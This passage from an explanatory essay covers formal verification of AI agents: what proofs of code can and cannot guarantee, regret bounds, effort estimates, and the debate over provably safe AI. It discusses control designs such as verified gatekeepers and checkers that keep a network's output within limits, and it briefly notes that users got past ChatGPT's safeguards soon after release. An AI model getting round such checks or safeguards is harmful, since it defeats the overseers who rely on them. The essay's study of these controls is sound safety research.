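For every system in the table, people could write down the top specification and agree on it. For CompCert it is the source program, and for Vosti it is 168 lines that define repeatable answers. The developers also shaped the code to suit the proof. For example, seL4 runs with interrupts disabled. Qin and colleagues designed Vosti to fix its GPU kernels at startup and to refuse any configuration that the verifier hasn't covered, even if it would run faster at that moment.

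Each link also joins two descriptions with exact semantics, and no system has much more than about 17,000 lines of verified code. The code either changes slowly or takes a lot of work to verify again. One seL4 feature that touched less than 5% of the kernel took about a person-year to verify. AI software changes faster. According to Qin and colleagues, GPU kernels that give the same result in any batch went from a blog post to production modes in major engines in under a year.

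A learning agent changes all the time, so whether it meets the last condition depends on what the theorem is about. Weights are data, and a theorem that holds for every setting of the weights still holds after any amount of training, but a theorem about one particular setting may be false after the next update.

Even the general kind of theorem may not hold if the weights change during a run. Vosti's proof fixes the weights W for the whole run, and its invariant requires each cached result to equal what a fresh run with W would compute. If an agent updated W while the engine was running, the cache would still hold results from the old weights, and the invariant would be false. The engine would have to empty its cache at every update.

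### The parts of an agent

| Part | State of the link | Nearest existing proof | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Exists for small, known models | MDP solvers | A proved route to machine code; Monte Carlo tree search |
| Belief update | Plausible | ProbCompCert's changes to Stan models | Rounding, the sampling loop, convergence |
| Network forward pass | Partly exists | Vosti; kernel proofs over real numbers | One theorem from the network's definition to the code that runs |
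| Learned weights | Lacks a specification | Single properties of small networks | An agreed statement of what the weights should do |
| Training code | Plausible for the update rule | TorchLean's gradient proofs | Any statement about the weights that result |
| Operating system | Exists on one core | seL4 | A verified graphics driver; control over device access to memory |
| Compiler | Exists for ordinary processors | CompCert, CakeML | A verified compiler for GPU code |
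| Processor | Exists for small designs | Light switch, Silver | Commercial designs |
| GPU | Missing | Proofs about formal models of PTX and of accelerators | Proof that a real chip matches its model |

The forward pass has received the most work. Vosti's proof covers scheduling and caching, and other proofs show that a few small kernels compute the right formula over the real numbers. Nobody has combined these proofs or bounded the rounding error.

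Vosti also uses only a single GPU, while companies run their largest models on several. When GPUs share a model, the engine must add up partial results from different chips, and the order of those additions again affects the rounding. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are also difficult. Some limit how many tokens a sub-network accepts, so a token's route can depend on other users' requests. Qin and colleagues say that Vosti would need routing rules that ignore the rest of the batch.

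A belief update does have a specification, Bayes' rule. With a finite list of hypotheses, a program could compute the result exactly, using fractions as the MDP solvers do. But the correctness theorem would not cover the choice of hypotheses. Suppose an agent considers only two success rates for its repairs, 90% and 10%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. If the true rate is 60% and 60 of the first 100 repairs succeed, the odds in favour of 90% are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. A verified program would compute these odds correctly, and the agent would be almost certain that the rate is 90% when it is 60%.

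A proof of the training code would not establish which weights training produces. A team could instead use certificate checking, leaving the training unproved and checking each finished network for a stated property. Even this is hard with existing tools, as the automatic verifiers' results on small reinforcement-learning networks show.

The check becomes easier if training also produces evidence. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes neural certificates. These are compact learned objects whose existence implies the property, and a small trusted program can check one with far less computation than it takes to find one. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls at every step until the system settles. It does the same job as the decreasing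 measure in CompCert's proof of branch tunnelling. The method suits a controller for a power grid or an engine, because engineers have equations for how those systems behave, but there are no comparable equations for the people a language model talks to.

### Computing the function and choosing well

Even a complete proof of the forward pass would establish only that the code computes F, the function the weights define, and not that F gives good action values.

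Suppose each number the code produces lies within e of F's exact value, and F's value lies within ε of the true value of the action. Then `best` picks an action that is at most

2(e + ε)

worse than the best one. A proof about the code can bound e. It can't bound ε, which depends on the training data and on the world. If e is 0.0001 and ε is 0.5, the limit is 1.0002, and the code accounts for 0.0002 of it.

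Faithful code is still useful because it lets people reason about F alone, as seL4's developers did with their abstract specification. If they prove that a small change in F's input can't change its output by more than some amount, the running code has that property too, apart from rounding. Without a proof that the code computes F, a fault in one compute kernel could break that property without anyone noticing.

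### A regret bound as the top specification

A specification can also require an agent to learn to choose well, without requiring good choices from the start. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy or adviser in a given set. The specification can include a regret bound, which limits that loss.

Some regret bounds hold without any assumption about probability. Suppose an agent must predict each day whether a machine will break, and it can consult n forecasters. Each starts with a weight of 1. The agent follows the weighted majority, then at the end of the day halves the weight of every forecaster that was wrong.

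When the agent makes a mistake, forecasters with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. After M mistakes by the agent, the total is at most n·(3/4)ᴹ. If the best forecaster has made m mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. Therefore (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n·(3/4)ᴹ, which gives

M ≤ 2.41 · (m + log₂ n).

If the best of eight forecasters is wrong 10 times, the agent makes at most 31 mistakes, however long it runs. The bound holds on every possible sequence of days, so it has the same form as the light switch's specification. T can be the set of traces in which the number of mistakes so far stays within the bound, and a chain like the light switch's could extend that theorem to a processor.

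The theorem would not establish that any forecaster is good. If the best one is wrong on 500 days out of 1,000, the bound allows 1,212 mistakes, which is more than the number of days. The argument also assumes that the agent finds out every day which forecasters were right, and the bound compares the agent's mistakes with the forecasters' mistakes on the days that actually occurred. If the agent's predictions influence the machine, those days might have gone differently had it followed one forecaster throughout.

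An agent that acts sees only the result of the action it took, so it has to experiment. Suppose it has two ways of repairing the machine, with rewards between 0 and 1 whose averages differ by d. It tries each method m times and then keeps to the one that did better. Over N repairs, its expected regret is at most

m·d + N·d·e^(−m·d²).

The first term is the loss from trying the worse method, and the second allows for the chance of settling on it. With d = 0.2, m = 200 and N = 10,000, the bound is about 41, while the loss from using the worse method throughout would be 2,000. This bound, like any requirement about probabilities, can't be written as a set of allowed traces, so a proof chain would need a semantics with probabilities at every level.

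It also assumes that the two averages never change. If the methods swapped averages just after the trial period, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent would most likely lose 0.2 on each of the remaining 9,600 repairs, or 1,920 in total.

Bounds of both kinds also fail to cover irreversible mistakes. If one of two buttons destroys the agent and nothing shows which, then any rule for the first press will probably fail in some possible world, and learning afterwards can't help. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI alignment, uses regret bounds to define a good agent and treats such traps as a central problem. In one of her results, the agent can hand some decisions to an adviser. The regret bound then holds in environments with traps, but only if the adviser avoids them, so the result replaces an assumption about the world with one about the adviser.

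An agent might also learn by rewriting its own code and require a proof before accepting each new version. It would then have to reason that whatever its proof system proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out the direct approach, because a consistent system can prove "if φ is provable here, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, took an early interest in this problem and in formal methods, and interviewed Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team in 2014. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) shows how HOL4 can pass from "φ is provable" to φ if one adds a strong axiom of set theory. With an infinite series of such axioms, the method extends to systems that replace themselves repeatedly. An agent whose code stays fixed while its weights change doesn't need these methods.

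### An estimate of the effort

Vosti's engine, without its GPU kernels, has 14,043 lines of code. Suppose a team wanted to prove a similar engine functionally correct, as seL4's developers did with their kernel. The simplest estimate multiplies the effort for a finished project by the ratio of code sizes. For seL4's kernel-specific proof, that is 11 × 14,043 / 7,500, or about 21 person-years. Other starting points give very different results:

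| Basis | Effort for the original | Estimate for 14,043 lines |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert in 2009 | 3 person-years for 5,900 lines | 7 person-years |
| seL4, if the team did a similar kernel again | 6 person-years for 7,500 lines | 11 |
| seL4, kernel-specific proof | 11 person-years for 7,500 lines | 21 |
| seL4, with tools and frameworks | 20 person-years for 7,500 lines | 37 |
| seL4, with abandoned work | 25 person-years for 7,500 lines | 47 |
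| Jacobi solver | 5.5 person-months for 60 lines | 107 |

The Jacobi figure is unrealistic as a forecast, since most of an inference engine is bookkeeping rather than numerical analysis. It does show that lines of code are a poor measure of what a proof has to establish, because short code can need a long mathematical proof. The engine's cache invariant might be easier or harder to prove than a kernel's invariants.

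Another reason to distrust the table is that it assumes effort grows in proportion to code. If effort instead followed the quadratic pattern in the seL4 proofs, 21 person-years would become 39. Klein and colleagues found that pattern in each of six projects, but the coefficients varied widely, and they say it is still an open question whether their results can support a predictive model. In most cases they got a close fit only after ignoring any detail in a statement that its proof never used, and a planner can only guess beforehand which details those will be. They also warn that new kinds of project run a greater risk of costing more than expected.

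A team using Verus would also write less of the proof by hand than seL4's developers did, and Rust's own checks rule out many of the memory errors that seL4's C proof had to exclude. AI systems may reduce the effort further. If they wrote 36% of the proof lines, the share that He and colleagues' system could cover on seL4, and effort were proportional to proof length, 21 person-years would fall to about 13.

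The engine is only one part of the agent. At CompCert's early rate, the 34,034 lines of proof for Koska and colleagues' kernels would take about 2.4 person-years, and a small planner about one more. With hand-written proofs, the engine, a few kernels and the planner would together take roughly 10 to 50 person-years. This estimate leaves out rounding, the graphics driver, the GPU compiler and all later maintenance, and the proofs would guarantee nothing about the weights. For comparison, Klein and colleagues estimate that seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering of embedded software.

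### The dispute over proofs for AI systems

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than the agent's code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would rest on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

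They argue against relying on tests because people can miss failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got past its safeguards within a day of release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers change their behavior, for example by driving more aggressively around such cars.

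A proof relative to a world model has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues try to address it in their definition, under which the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The verified MDP solvers already give this kind of guarantee, with the MDP as the world model. But if the model is wrong, a policy can be bad even though its certificate is valid, as happened with the planner whose model had repairs always succeeding.

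*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. It proposes hardware that runs a program only if there is a proof that the program meets a set specification. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false, so people could accept proofs from an AI they don't trust.

Their plan avoids having to verify the weights by leaving them out of the final system. They expect that powerful programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover the useful algorithm and then write it as ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automatic tool studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. His group then used the verification language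 Dafny to prove that this algorithm adds all numbers correctly.

Addition is the easy case because its specification fits on one line. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite translation and chatbots as tasks that networks do better than any program people know how to write. For these tasks, somebody would need to write the program and define a good answer. Without that definition, the code that replaces the weights would lack a specification, just as the weights did.

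The most detailed criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), in which he argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for example, but the guarantee covered only faults within the program. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. He thinks adequate models of most of the threats that worry people are out of reach. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, while predicting how a new virus harms people would mean simulating something like 36 trillion human cells over several years.

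One critic replies in a comment on the post that the proposals concern narrower questions. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Dickson also assumes his opponents promise a failure rate of zero. That is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's position than to that of Dalrymple and colleagues, who explicitly accept an upper limit on the probability of harm.

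The narrower questions resemble the specifications in the first table, because people can write them down and engineers can design the machine around them. But they guarantee less, since a list of pathogens leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Harm outside the machine is even harder to specify. The light switch's set T limits what the device itself may do. But a rule that an agent must never set off an unknown fault in somebody else's server would need a description of everyone else's servers, including the faults their owners haven't found.

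Dickson also predicted that AI would not give major help with the threats he discusses until superintelligence, if then. He accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving but expected modelling and specification to be the obstacles. AI agents have since proved large parts of compilers, kernels and program logics, but so far people have had to decide what to prove. This fits his distinction between proof and specification, and it makes the effort of proof a much weaker objection than it was in 2024.

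In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Falling proof costs don't fully answer this objection, because a proved system can also be slower or do less. Vosti, for instance, still processes prompts more slowly than the engines it competes with.

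Where a component has no specification, a team can verify a small checker on its output. Suppose a network proposes speeds for a vehicle, and a verified program passes each proposal to the motor only if it is below a limit computed from the distance sensor, and otherwise brakes. The theorem then covers every command that reaches the motor, whatever the network does, and seL4 can stop the network's code from bypassing the checker. The light switch's proof already has this form, since it holds for every value a device load can return. The checker can enforce only conditions it can compute from its inputs, so it can apply a speed limit but can't tell whether a faulty sensor has missed a pedestrian. It also needs a safe fallback, and braking on a motorway may be unsafe.

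ARIA called off the selection of a team for specialised machine-learning research in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, shortly before applications closed, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

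The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely consensus is less likely and has turned to making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers can write specifications for such systems, but a general agent's choices remain much harder to specify. The programme's later goals still include controllers that contain neural networks.

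Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people examine a specification, for example by searching for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also studies how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks its specification allows.
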